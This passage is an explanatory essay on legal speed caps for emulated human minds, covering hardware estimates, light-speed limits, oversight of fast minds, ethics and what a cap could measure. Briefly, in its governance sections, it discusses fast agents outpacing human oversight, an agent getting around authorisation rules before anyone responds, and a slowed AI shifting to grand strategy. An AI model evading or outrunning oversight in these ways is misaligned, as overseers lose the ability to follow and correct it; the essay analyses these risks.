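# Speed limits on emulated minds: what they would measure and whether they could be enforced

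## What is an emulated mind, and what sets how fast it runs?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and doing so would take three stages. First, a laboratory would preserve the brain, slice or swell the tissue, and image it finely enough to show the individual connections between neurons, destroying the original brain in the process. Software would then turn the images into a model that records which neurons connect, how strongly, and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Finally, a computer would run the model, supplying it with artificial senses and translating its output into speech or movement.

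Simulated time is how long a biological brain would have taken to produce the activity that the computer has simulated so far. Calendar time is the time shown by ordinary clocks outside the computer. An emulation's speed ratio is its simulated time divided by calendar time, so one that simulates ten hours of thought in one calendar hour runs at 10×, and 1× is human speed. Writers on the subject usually assume that subjective time, meaning time as the emulated person experiences it, passes at the same rate as simulated time.

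A speed limit on emulated minds would be a legal maximum for that ratio. How much the limit would matter depends on how fast emulations could run without it. Estimates range from about human speed to a million times faster, and most of that gap comes from different assumptions about hardware.

### How close anyone is

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the field, uses "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour and "simulation" for one that only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style well enough. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

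By that standard, the field has good wiring diagrams of a few small animals and some partial models built on them. The worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has had a complete diagram since 1986, and models that join its nervous system to a simulated body now reproduce basic behaviours. The adult fruit fly has around 140,000 neurons and several complete diagrams. Whole-brain models of the fly, with much simplified neurons, correctly predict circuits involved in feeding and grooming. Teams have imaged the whole brain of the zebrafish larva and are still correcting the reconstruction. Larger brains have been reconstructed only in part. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest dense reconstruction covers one cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain. The largest human reconstruction also covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and its first release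 included 104 neurons that people had fully checked.

Researchers have nonetheless run models with as many neurons as a human brain, mainly to see whether a supercomputer could cope. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, spread 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another) over 14,012 graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that also do most AI computing. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. In the terms used above, the speed ratio was between 1/65 and 1/119. (The technical literature often quotes the inverse, a "real-time factor" of 65 to 118.8, in which a bigger number means a slower run.)

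This model matched a human brain only in its number of neurons. Lu and colleagues based its wiring on medical scans of a co-author, which show bulk connections between small blocks of tissue but not individual synapses. They gave cortical neurons 1,000 inputs on average, though real ones can have up to 10,000, and left out learning and signal delays between neurons. The model's activity helped predict how pleasant the same co-author would find a set of pictures, with a correlation of 0.575. This is a result about brain imaging, and the model is still far from a copy of him.

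Schons has guessed elsewhere, on what he calls optimistic assumptions, that a first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. He says the date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The date is uncertain partly because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, which also makes every speed estimate uncertain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's influential 2008 roadmap put the computing requirement between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open.

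### The time allowed for one step

A computer simulates a brain in small steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so one simulated second takes 10,000 steps. In each step, the processors update every neuron's voltage, identify which neurons have fired, and send those spikes to the neurons they affect. Since no single chip can hold a human brain, many of the spikes have to travel between chips. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the machines exchange spikes at regular intervals in one collective operation. This ensures that no neuron is simulated past the time when a signal should have reached it, but it also means that every processor has to wait for the slowest one.

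This gives a simple budget. At human speed each step may take 100 microseconds of calendar time. At a speed ratio of N the allowance is

$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{100}{N}\ \text{microseconds},$$

which comes to 20 microseconds at 5×, 10 at 10× and 1 at 100×. A message and its reply between two machines in a data centre take something like a microsecond even when the network is good. At 100×, then, an ordinary cluster that synchronised at every step would spend the whole allowance on the exchange and have nothing left for computing.

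According to an informal 2026 estimate, an emulation on present-day hardware would occupy about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could run at up to about 5×, with 10× out of reach. An AI model drafted much of the estimate, so the figures need checking, and most of them can be rebuilt from better sources.

The first requirement is memory, because a processor needs quick access to the state of every neuron and synapse. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the brain's state takes between 16,000 and 32,000 chips. The figure of 20,000 is reasonable, though somewhat lucky. The informal estimate adds memory for long-term learning, which the survey's version omits, then returns to 20,000 by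 deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that this deletion is harmless, and without it the count is nearer 40,000.

Dividing the brain among 20,000 chips puts 4.3 million neurons on each. The estimate models each neuron as five electrically linked compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how a nerve cell fires. This takes about 3,450 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond, or 690 per compartment, which is within the range of a few hundred to well over a thousand that Zanichelli and colleagues give for those equations. A step of 0.1 simulated milliseconds therefore takes 345 operations per neuron, or 1.5 billion per chip. An H100 working at its peak rate of about 130 trillion low-precision operations per second completes them in 11 microseconds. At 5× real time, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves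 9 for everything else. At 10×, the limit is 10 microseconds, so the arithmetic alone takes too long, even before any spikes are sent.

The 11 microseconds is a best case, because real programs seldom reach a chip's peak rate. It also assumes 16-bit numbers, which carry about three significant digits, and simulating a neuron near its firing threshold may require more precision. With 32-bit numbers, the time doubles to 22 microseconds, which is too slow for a 5× speedup.

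Memory traffic is a bigger worry. The estimate assumes event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues say this cuts the work by a couple of orders of magnitude, though by less in dense and busy networks. Even so, if 170 trillion synapses (the survey cites 164 trillion for the neocortex alone) each receive one spike per simulated second, near the low end of the 0.5 to 4 that human recordings typically show, each chip has to update 850,000 synapses in every step. If an update moves 64 bytes in and out of memory, the total is 54 megabytes, which an H100 would need 18 microseconds to move at its rated speed of about three terabytes a second. The actual speed would be lower, because the synapses that a spike reaches are scattered across memory, and scattered access achieves perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of the rated speed. At 30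 per cent, the step takes 60 microseconds and the emulation runs at less than 2×, while at 10 per cent it runs slower than real time.

On this machine, 5× human speed looks like the optimistic end of the range, and roughly human speed is a better guess. Even that guess assumes that five compartments per neuron are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that highly detailed models might need hundreds, and with one hundred, the neuron arithmetic alone would take about 230 microseconds per step.

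The only relevant experiment is even less encouraging. Lu and colleagues used the simplest kind of spiking neuron, which needs 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond by the survey's figures. With about six million neurons on each GPU, a chip that performs ten trillion operations a second should have needed around 25 microseconds for the neuron arithmetic in each simulated millisecond. Each simulated millisecond actually took at least 65,000 microseconds. Lu and colleagues blame memory access and the heavy traffic of spikes between chips. The brain's unevenness makes this worse, because some chips hold much more active tissue than others and the rest must wait for them. Assigning neurons to chips more carefully cut peak traffic by up to half, but the simulation still ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Reaching 5× real time would require a 300-fold to 600-fold speedup, with neuron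 models that need more computation. Newer chips supply some of that, and event-driven software may supply more, but no one has demonstrated it at this scale.

The other half of the estimate, that 10× is impossible, is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes the number of chips stays at 20,000. With 200,000 chips, each would handle a tenth as many neurons, so computing and memory traffic would take roughly a tenth as long. Communication time would not change. The main obstacle to reaching 10× is therefore the price of the chips, and the network becomes the obstacle near 100×.

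Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 per calendar hour, or $20,000 to $80,000 across the estimated range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At 1×, $40,000 would buy one hour of one person's thought. If 5× were possible, it would buy five hours at $8,000 each. Running slowly would save very little, because the chips are needed to hold the brain in memory, and a slow brain takes up as much memory as a fast one. xAI's Colossus cluster, built with 100,000 H100s, would have room for about five people.

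### The case for a million-fold speed-up

In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation ("em" for short) should stay nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range. This is because a brain has billions of slow parts that work at the same time. If one processor serves a thousand neurons in turn, ten processors can serve a hundred each, and the brain runs ten times as fast for ten times the money. Adding processors keeps working this way until every neuron has its own hardware. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still almost proportional the "top cheap" speed, and he thinks it could be at least a million times human speed.

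He reaches this conclusion in two ways. The first is to compare signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If travel time is what limits a brain, an electronic one of the same size could run faster by that factor. The second is to compare computing speeds. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, whereas the fastest laboratory circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could work out one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching times, it would finish in 15 nanoseconds, about a million times faster than the neuron.

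The allowance of 10,000 cycles has to cover 20 milliseconds, which is 200 steps of the usual size, so the program has only 50 cycles per step. The five-compartment neuron needs about 345 operations per step. A small dedicated circuit would keep up if it did seven of them at once.

The switching time is harder to accept because it describes single circuits in a laboratory. Processors run far slower, partly because of heat. The GPUs in the experiment by Lu and colleagues ran at 1.1 billion cycles a second, about 600 times slower than the circuits in Hanson's calculation. At that clock rate, his formula gives a speed-up of about 2,200 instead of over a million. Hanson acknowledges that the million-fold speed-up depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough to justify using the fastest circuits, and that the top cheap speed could otherwise be lower.

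The machine's size matters just as much, because the signal argument assumes one as big as a brain, around 17 centimetres long. A cluster of 20,000 GPUs fills a large hall. If the hall is 100 metres across, signals have to travel some 600 times further, and the lower bound falls from one million to about 2,000. That figure also assumes that the chips are arranged like the tissue they model, so that most spikes travel only a short way. The fastest nerve fibre carries a signal 12 millimetres in 0.1 milliseconds, so with this layout each chip would need to exchange data only with nearby chips at each step, and the simulation could do without the collective exchange that holds present simulations back. But the smaller the piece of brain on each chip, the larger the share of its connections that cross to another chip, so the demand for communication grows faster than the number of chips.

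The two estimates therefore hardly contradict each other. The first assumes existing chips, each shared among millions of neurons, connected by a general-purpose network in a system sized by its memory needs. The second assumes hardware that nobody has built, with a separate circuit for every neuron, memory beside each circuit, everything packed into the volume of a head, and cheap cooling. Without the dense packing and exotic switching speed, but still with one circuit per neuron, the estimated speedup is in the low thousands. A 10× limit would have no effect under the first set of conditions but would be very restrictive under the second.

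Fast emulation would need machines designed for it, because general progress in computing will not close the gap by itself. Memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips limit an emulation's speed, and both have grown more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues note that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years would multiply processing power by more than 200 but bandwidth between chips by only about five.

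### Small networks already run faster than life

Such machines exist for small pieces of brain. Researchers have for years compared simulators on a standard model of a patch of cortex with tens of thousands of neurons, called the cortical microcircuit. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that an early attempt on SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating neurons, ran 20 times slower than real time. The engineers had to allow 400,000 clock cycles for each step so that the processing would always finish before the next step began. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran the full model faster than real time on a single conventional computer. ("Sub-realtime" means taking less than real time.) neuroAIx, a simulator built from reprogrammable chips with a dedicated unit for routing spikes, has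 since reached 20 times real-time speed, according to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*.

Changing the hardware and software while keeping the same brain model raised the speed on one benchmark from 1/20 to 20 times biological speed, a 400-fold increase. This is decent evidence for half of Hanson's argument, that simulated spiking neurons aren't tied to biological speed and run much faster on hardware that suits them. Neuroscientists also have a reason to keep increasing the speed. Kurth and colleagues want to study learning and development, which unfold over hours and days and so are slow to simulate in real time.

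A simulated patch of cortex is poor evidence about whole brains, because it fits into a few machines, or into on-chip memory, which is orders of magnitude faster to access than external memory. A human emulation needs about two petabytes. If each chip had one gigabyte of on-chip memory, the emulation would take two million chips, and getting spikes from one chip to another would again be a problem, on a larger scale than before. Hala Point, a specialised brain-inspired system at Sandia National Laboratories, can represent 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 such systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and about 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

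*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* also distinguishes two ways of keeping up with real time, which will matter to anyone writing a rule. A simulator can keep up on average, finishing a long run in the right total time while lagging at busy moments and catching up in quiet ones, or it can handle every spike within its own time step, which is much harder. The two differ in practice because brain activity comes in waves. The larger simulation run by Lu and colleagues also slowed with activity, taking almost twice as long when the neurons fired four times as often. Unless its speed were regulated, an emulation on shared hardware would run faster or slower depending on what the person was thinking about.

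### How far apart fast minds can talk

The speed of light sets another limit, which no chip design can avoid. To a mind that runs fast, signals from elsewhere seem to arrive late. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson (an engineer, not to be confused with Hanson) assumes that a conversation still feels like a telephone call if each speaker waits no more than two subjective seconds for a reply. At human speed, light can travel 300,000 kilometres and back in that time. At a million times human speed, two subjective seconds last two microseconds, so the speakers can be no more than 300 metres apart.

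The table shows this alongside the budget for one step. The last column is calculated from Henson's two seconds, and the other columns from a step of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Speed ratio | Calendar time per step | Distance light travels in one step | Greatest distance for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 30 km | 300,000 km |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 30,000 km |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 3,000 km |
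| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | 300 km |
| 1,000,000× | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | 300 m |

At speeds up to about 15×, any two emulations on Earth could chat comfortably, since the far side of the planet is 20,000 kilometres away by the surface. Real cables lower that limit somewhat, because their signals travel slower than light in a vacuum and their routes are seldom straight. At 100× a conversation could still span much of a continent, and at 1,000× it would have to stay within a region. At a million, a question sent to the other side of the world and answered at once would take a day and a half of subjective time. Henson's figures, three days for that exchange and two months for one with the Moon, are about double what the distances imply, but the corrected delays are still long.

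He then estimates how many people such a fast community could hold. Following a suggestion by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, he assumes that each mind runs on a computer the size of a coffee cup, and that these computers cover the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean for cooling. That gives about 28 million residents at a million times human speed, each drawing 20 kilowatts. A community running ten times faster must have a tenth of the diameter, and so a hundredth of the surface, which leaves room for 280,000 residents at ten million times human speed and 2,800 at a hundred million. The hardware is pure speculation, but the scaling follows from geometry and would hold for computers of any size arranged in the same way.

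The speed of light restricts live conversation between distant minds that both stay fast. An emulation that needs to talk to somebody far away can slow down for the call, or pause until the answer comes and notice no wait. It can also move closer. Henson imagines leaving about a tenth of the computers empty so that a visiting mind can run for a while on a machine near the person it has come to see.

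## Why limit the speed of emulated minds, and what speaks against it?

An emulation that can slow down for a conversation can also choose not to. At 10× human speed, she would live through about a week between breakfast and midnight. The case for a legal limit rests on how this affects anyone who has to supervise her or compete with her.

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) gives the fullest account of the general problem. He discusses fast computing of every kind, and explicitly sets aside faster-than-human minds when he asks whether government could speed up, but his reasoning extends to such minds without much trouble.

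If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice. Trouble starts when one thing speeds up and whatever steers it does not. Sandberg takes the mechanism from control theory, where a controller, such as a thermostat or a helmsman, measures something, compares it with a target and makes a correction. A late correction responds to conditions that have already changed, so the helmsman turns too far, then too far back, and the boat swings from side to side. If the delay gets long enough, the controller may lose track altogether, sometimes suddenly, and can then do more harm than good.

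Suppose a city puts an emulated official who runs at 10× human speed in charge of its finances, and a committee of biological people meets every Monday to oversee her. She lives through seventy simulated days between meetings. If the members study a report for a week before voting on it, they are voting on figures that are ten of her weeks old. The figures might show overspending that she corrected long ago. An order to cut spending then comes on top of her own cut, and a week later the members read that spending is now too low and order the reverse. She can explain this at the meeting, but then they are relying on her word rather than on anything they have checked.

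At 10×, the committee has only one week to review ten weeks of the official's work, whereas a company board that meets quarterly has three months to review three months of business. The seventy days she spends between meetings are not long in themselves, since many boards meet only four times a year. To see her once in each of her weeks, the committee would have to meet every 17 hours. At 100×, the gap between Monday meetings grows to nearly two simulated years, and at 1,000× to nineteen. Sandberg also worries about how much a learning system changes, however short the calendar time. If the official were nineteen years older at each meeting, the committee might reasonably doubt that she was still the person it had appointed.

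The damage the gap does depends on what she controls. If she runs road repairs, contractors work no faster and reports of potholes arrive at the usual rate, so she mostly gets more time to think between events. Sandberg makes the general point that nobody can sensibly make decisions faster than the information comes in. The gap is dangerous when her actions take effect as fast as she can think of them, as when she moves money, changes software or makes deals with other fast emulations.

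The city could close the gap without slowing her down by hiring emulated auditors who also run at 10×, since on Sandberg's account nothing changes if controller and controlled speed up together. Biological people would still have to oversee the auditors, though perhaps less closely. Governments already work in layers like this, with constitutions that change slowly, laws that change faster and policies that change faster still. This works as long as each layer can follow the next. Sandberg suggests that a failure of this kind of oversight may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new instruments that banks were trading.

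Another option is to delay actions instead of slowing thought. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise a decisive step. It argues that, for superintelligent AI, such delays hold back the fastest agents most, because they lose so little time elsewhere. It also concedes that where everything is digital and there is no independent physical lock, an agent that gets around the rules can act before anyone responds. One of its examples is financial transfers at machine speed, which are the official's line of work.

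Differences in speed also create differences in power. Sandberg notes that when the fastest competitor wins outright, being quick matters more than being good, and those who cannot afford speed fall further behind. The slowest participant also sets the pace of a conversation, which gives fast minds a reason to deal mainly with one another. For example, the city's official could settle a budget with her fast counterparts in other cities on Tuesday, and by Monday the committee would have a finished agreement that nobody wanted to reopen.

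Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also worry that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate, but on the timescale of digital minds, a biological person would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a society has one such upheaval every fifty years of its own time, then at 10× there is one every five calendar years, or sixteen in a life of eighty years. At 1,000× there is one every 18 days, although wars also need factories and armies, which would not speed up so much. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires an extremely stable peace and firm social and economic protections. They don't propose a speed limit, though one would lengthen the calendar time between upheavals.

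Sandberg thinks governments are unlikely to control the growth of technology in general, but that they can certainly "mandate speed limits", and he gives the example of deliberate delays on stock markets. He gives no figure for minds, and nobody else seems to have proposed one for emulations, so the 10× limit used here is only a round number.

### A floor and a ceiling

A law limiting the speed of a person's mind would also affect how that person lives, and the ethical argument has so far concerned a minimum speed more than a maximum. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, observes that human rights typically depend on dealings with other people and with institutions. An emulation that runs too slowly or too quickly relative to everyone else cannot take part in those dealings, because social life moves too fast for it or biological people respond too slowly. He concludes that emulated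 people need access to real-time interaction to enjoy human rights. The writer George Dvorsky, covering a talk by Sandberg in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, took up the idea as "time-rate rights" and wanted to add it to a list that began with the right not to be shut down.

Robin Hanson, in *Random Rights Are Bad*, compares requiring emulations to run at human speed or faster to a law that every meal on sale must come with free drinks, a waiter and a tablecloth. Food trucks would close, leaving diners with only expensive restaurants. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so requiring 1× would multiply the cost of one that runs at a thousandth of human speed by about a thousand, and many slow, cheap lives would never begin. Hanson adds that, by Sandberg's reasoning, the law should also stop people from living in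 remote places or refusing to own a smartphone.

One of Hanson's readers replied that people can decline the free drinks. If emulated people can waive the right, the cheap life stays available and the law only stops others from forcing it on them. Bostrom and Shulman give reason to distrust such waivers. Whoever creates a digital mind may be able to engineer its consent, and one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an exploited underclass.

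Hanson's arithmetic also holds only down to a certain speed. Below that speed, memory becomes the main cost and slowing down further saves little, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out. The 20,000-chip machine described earlier has already reached that point at human speed, so a minimum speed of 1× would price out hardly anyone, unless slow emulations could use cheaper storage.

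A right to run at 1× restricts whoever controls the hardware but leaves the emulated person free to go faster, while a cap restricts the emulated person too. A legislature could enact both and let emulated people choose any speed from, say, 1× to 10×.

Hanson's point about cost does not apply to the speed ceiling, which removes the expensive lives and leaves the cheap ones. But his broader point still applies. He holds that taking away options is usually bad and that anyone who proposes it owes a specific argument. Another of his readers applied this to a case in which rich emulations run so fast that poor ones can't follow the discussions in which the rich decide everyone's fate. The reader compared this to rich people moving to a private island that only private jets can reach. On this view, the poor have no more right to forbid such speeds than to forbid the move.

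The comparison works for a recluse who runs at 1,000× to read novels in a simulated library, because she takes nothing from people outside except the hardware she pays for. The comparison works much less well if the fast minds also govern people outside. A restaurant meal concerns only the cook and the diner, but a finance official's speed affects every taxpayer in the city, and none of them agreed to it. Effects on third parties are therefore a much stronger reason to cap the speed of people who hold power over others than to cap everyone's. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think that freedoms of speech, thought and reproduction will need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech.

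Hanson himself allows that people can gain strategically from having fewer options, and a race for speed could be such a case. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson expects uploaded people to keep accelerating, each wanting to think faster than the person they are trying to impress, until everyone reaches the hardware's limit. Sandberg likewise expects overinvestment wherever the fastest takes all. If everyone pays to run ten times faster and nobody's rank changes, a shared speed limit would have saved each of them that expense.

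However, speed gives an emulation more life as well as higher rank. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that the well-being somebody gains from a longer life should be measured in subjective time. By that measure, a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year has lived a thousand years, and a cap would take most of them away. Part of that loss is only delay, since emulations do not age and could live those years later, but they could still die. If an emulation has a one per cent risk of destruction in each calendar year, it can expect to live about 100 calendar years, which is 100,000 subjective years at 1,000× speed but only 1,000 at 10×. An emulation under a cap might reasonably ask for compensation or to be housed in a very safe data centre.

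### What a careful leader could do with the time

Some people want fast emulations because they are afraid of other kinds of AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines an arms race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. She says the United States built the nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. If a project with a similar lead gets brain emulation first, and has enough hardware to run its researchers at 1,000×, they gain four thousand years to design safety measures. A later discussion, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, makes a more modest version of the argument, that while others try to make AI safety researchers more productive, uploading would "simply" run them faster.

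A 10× cap would cut Salamon's four thousand years to forty, but her figure assumes that the researchers never have to wait for anything. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* stresses that tests take time however clever the tester is, which limits how fast anyone can make progress. Salamon points out that computers would seem slower to fast emulations, and counts this as an advantage because hardware would no longer keep getting more powerful while they tried to understand the AI programs that run on it. But a researcher running at 1,000× would also wait nineteen subjective years for an experiment that occupies a computer for one calendar week.

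Suppose each simulated year of thought needs one calendar month of tests that nobody can hurry, and that the work cannot go on until the results arrive. At a speed ratio of N, a year of thought then takes 1/N calendar years plus a twelfth of a year's wait, so a four-year lead yields

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{12}}\ \text{years of thought.}$$

| Speed ratio | Years of thought in a four-year lead, with no waiting | With one month of tests per year of thought |
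|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 | 3.7 |
| 5× | 20 | 14 |
| 10× | 40 | 22 |
| 100× | 400 | 43 |
| 1,000× | 4,000 | 47 |

The one-month wait is an invented figure, but any wait of this kind has the same effect. With a one-month wait, a careful leader capped at 10× loses about half of the available thought, compared with 99 per cent under Salamon's assumption. Work that is mostly proofs or philosophy would lose more, because it involves little waiting for experiments.

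The extra years also go to whoever happens to be in the lead, careful or not. Salamon grants that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner, and she describes brain emulation as an unstable stage on the way to something else. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* contains the same tension. It describes an uploaded person as very powerful, through fast and self-modified thought, and cut off from humanity, and still judges the risk worth taking because such a person might be able to end the danger from AI. (The harm in its title comes from partial emulations, which AI developers could exploit on the way.)

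In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would be slower then and the effects on society more gradual. A legal speed cap would prolong that slow period. They disagree with Salamon about who needs the time, since she wants it for one trusted project and they want it for the rest of the world to adjust. A cap would help the world adjust at the trusted project's expense, so it is more appealing the less confident one is that the leading project will be the careful one.

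### If the cap catches nobody

There may also be few or no emulations to limit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the source of the estimate that present-day chips would allow at most about 5×, argues that emulations will arrive too late and cost too much to matter. The author expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. The first human emulation would follow at least about a year later, even if AI does the research. An hour of work would cost 40 to 200 times as much from an emulated person as from a senior professional. The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

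If physics and budgets already limit emulations to 5×, a legal limit of 10× would have no effect. That shows only that 10× is the wrong limit for that hardware. The earlier estimates suggest that machines with a separate circuit for every neuron might reach speedups in the low thousands, and a legislature would find it easier to set a limit before anyone owned such a machine than to impose one afterwards.

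The competition from other AI is harder to answer. If AI systems already act faster than any committee can follow, a cap on emulations would not help the committee keep up. It could even make control harder, because fast emulated auditors are one of the few ways to bring human judgement up to the speed of the AI. A cap that applied to them but not to the AI would slow down the controller, which Sandberg's analysis warns against. Judging by the 2026 estimate, such auditors probably would not help much anyway. Small errors in the emulation could leave an uploaded person effectively drunk or insane, and people can inspect the internal states of an AI model much more easily than those of an emulation.

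A speed limit would be more useful if emulations arrived before other advanced AI. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers this possibility. Emulations might surpass ordinary people through speed or copying and still be less intelligent than later kinds of AI. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions, and emulations would be the fastest minds in the period between them. They would also be the fastest minds if governments had halted other AI development. The 2026 estimate treats a global moratorium as the most favourable case for emulation, but gives only about a 1 per cent chance that the world both agrees on one and finds emulations useful. A speed limit on emulations would address a real problem in either case, but in the more likely case that fast AI is already widespread, it makes sense only as part of a limit that also covers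 AI.

The closest thing to such a proposal is Lester Leong's *Slowed ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Leong suggests running very capable AI on DNA computers or other chemical systems that nobody could speed up past a certain point, so that it would think more slowly than people and they could follow and interrupt it. He gives no number. A follow-up, *AI alignment via slow substrates*, raises the possibility that a sufficiently advanced model would notice it was too slow to be effective and rely more on grand strategy, where quick reactions matter less. Leong also admits that even old computers are faster than people at some tasks, such as arithmetic, so it is unclear what "slower than human thought" would mean for a machine. An emulation can at least be compared with the biological brain whose activity it reproduces, but "ten times human speed" has no fixed meaning for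 an AI system that copies no particular brain.

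## What quantity would a speed limit measure?

An inspector at a data centre cannot see how fast an emulated mind is thinking. She can read the chips' data sheets and the electricity meter, ask for the software's logs, and examine the work produced. A speed cap therefore has to limit something she can check, and the operator shouldn't be able to keep that measurement constant while speeding up the emulated person. Most of the obvious candidates don't meet the second requirement.

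### Clock frequency and operations per second

An ordinary processor works to a clock, an electronic pulse that paces its operations. The frequency is on the data sheet, so it would be very easy to regulate. But an emulation's speed depends just as much on how many clock cycles the machine spends on each step of the simulation. If a step covers Δt seconds of simulated time and takes k cycles of a clock running at f cycles per second, the speed ratio is

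$$r = \frac{f\,\Delta t}{k}.$$

In the early cortical test described above, SpiNNaker spent 400,000 cycles on each step of 0.1 simulated milliseconds. It ran at a twentieth of real time, which implies a clock of 200 million cycles per second. Robin Hanson's imagined neuron circuit would finish the same step in 50 cycles. At the same clock frequency, that circuit would run at 400 times real time, or 8,000 times faster than SpiNNaker did. An operator can also reduce k by buying more chips and giving each one fewer neurons. Some brain-inspired chips have no common clock.

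Operations per second is a better candidate because it adds up across chips, but nobody can say how many operations make a second of thought. With the five-compartment neurons of the informal estimate discussed earlier, a program that updates every synapse at every step needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to run a human brain at 1×, and 98 per cent of those operations are for synapses. If each synapse receives one spike a second, an event-driven program needs about 100 operations per spike, and the total falls to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

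Suppose a legislature had written its 10× cap as 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, based on the first program. Under that cap, the second program could run at about 440× human speed, if memory and the network could keep up. If the legislature had used the second program instead, the cap would limit anyone still using the first to about a quarter of human speed.

### Copies and speed from the same machine

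A limit on operations also leaves open how the operator divides them up. Let C be the total computing power in use, c₁ the power that one emulation needs at human speed, N the number of copies and r their speed ratio. Each copy uses r times c₁, so

$$N \times r = \frac{C}{c_1}.$$

If the copies run at different speeds, the left-hand side becomes the sum of their speed ratios. If c₁ is 20,000 H100 chips, a data centre with two million chips has a product of 100, so it could run a hundred people at 1×, ten at 10×, or one at 100×.

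A compute cap limits the product, however the operator splits it, while a speed cap limits r but not N. The table compares a compute cap of two million chips with a speed cap of 10×.

| Arrangement | Chips needed | Under the compute cap | Under the speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at 1× | 2 million | allowed | allowed |
| 10 copies at 10× | 2 million | allowed | allowed |
| 1 copy at 100× | 2 million | allowed | forbidden |
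| 1,000 copies at 10× | 200 million | forbidden | allowed |

The committee that oversees the city's finance official fears an official who lives through nearly two years between Monday meetings. The compute cap permits such an official, while the speed cap rules her out but permits a thousand officials at 10×. How much that matters depends on how well extra copies can substitute for speed, which varies with the work.

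Real machines can't reach every combination of copies and speed that the identity allows. Memory limits the number of copies, so two million H100s hold about a hundred emulated people even if each runs at a tenth of human speed. The network limits how fast any one of them can run. The identity is therefore an upper bound, and it is most accurate at intermediate speeds, where the hardware each emulation needs is roughly proportional to its speed.

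The other difficulty is that c₁ changes. Switching to event-driven software alone would raise the product about 44-fold on the same hardware, so a compute cap, unlike a speed cap, would need revising whenever programmers found a more efficient method. A tenfold speed-up is still tenfold when it takes less computation.

### What counts as a second of thought

The speed ratio is therefore the natural choice, because it doesn't depend on what else the machine is doing and the program has to track simulated time anyway. But the ratio needs a reference clock to show how much simulated time has passed, and changes to the software can make that clock ambiguous or remove it. No one seems to have proposed a reference clock for a law of this kind, so the suggestions below are inferred from how such programs work.

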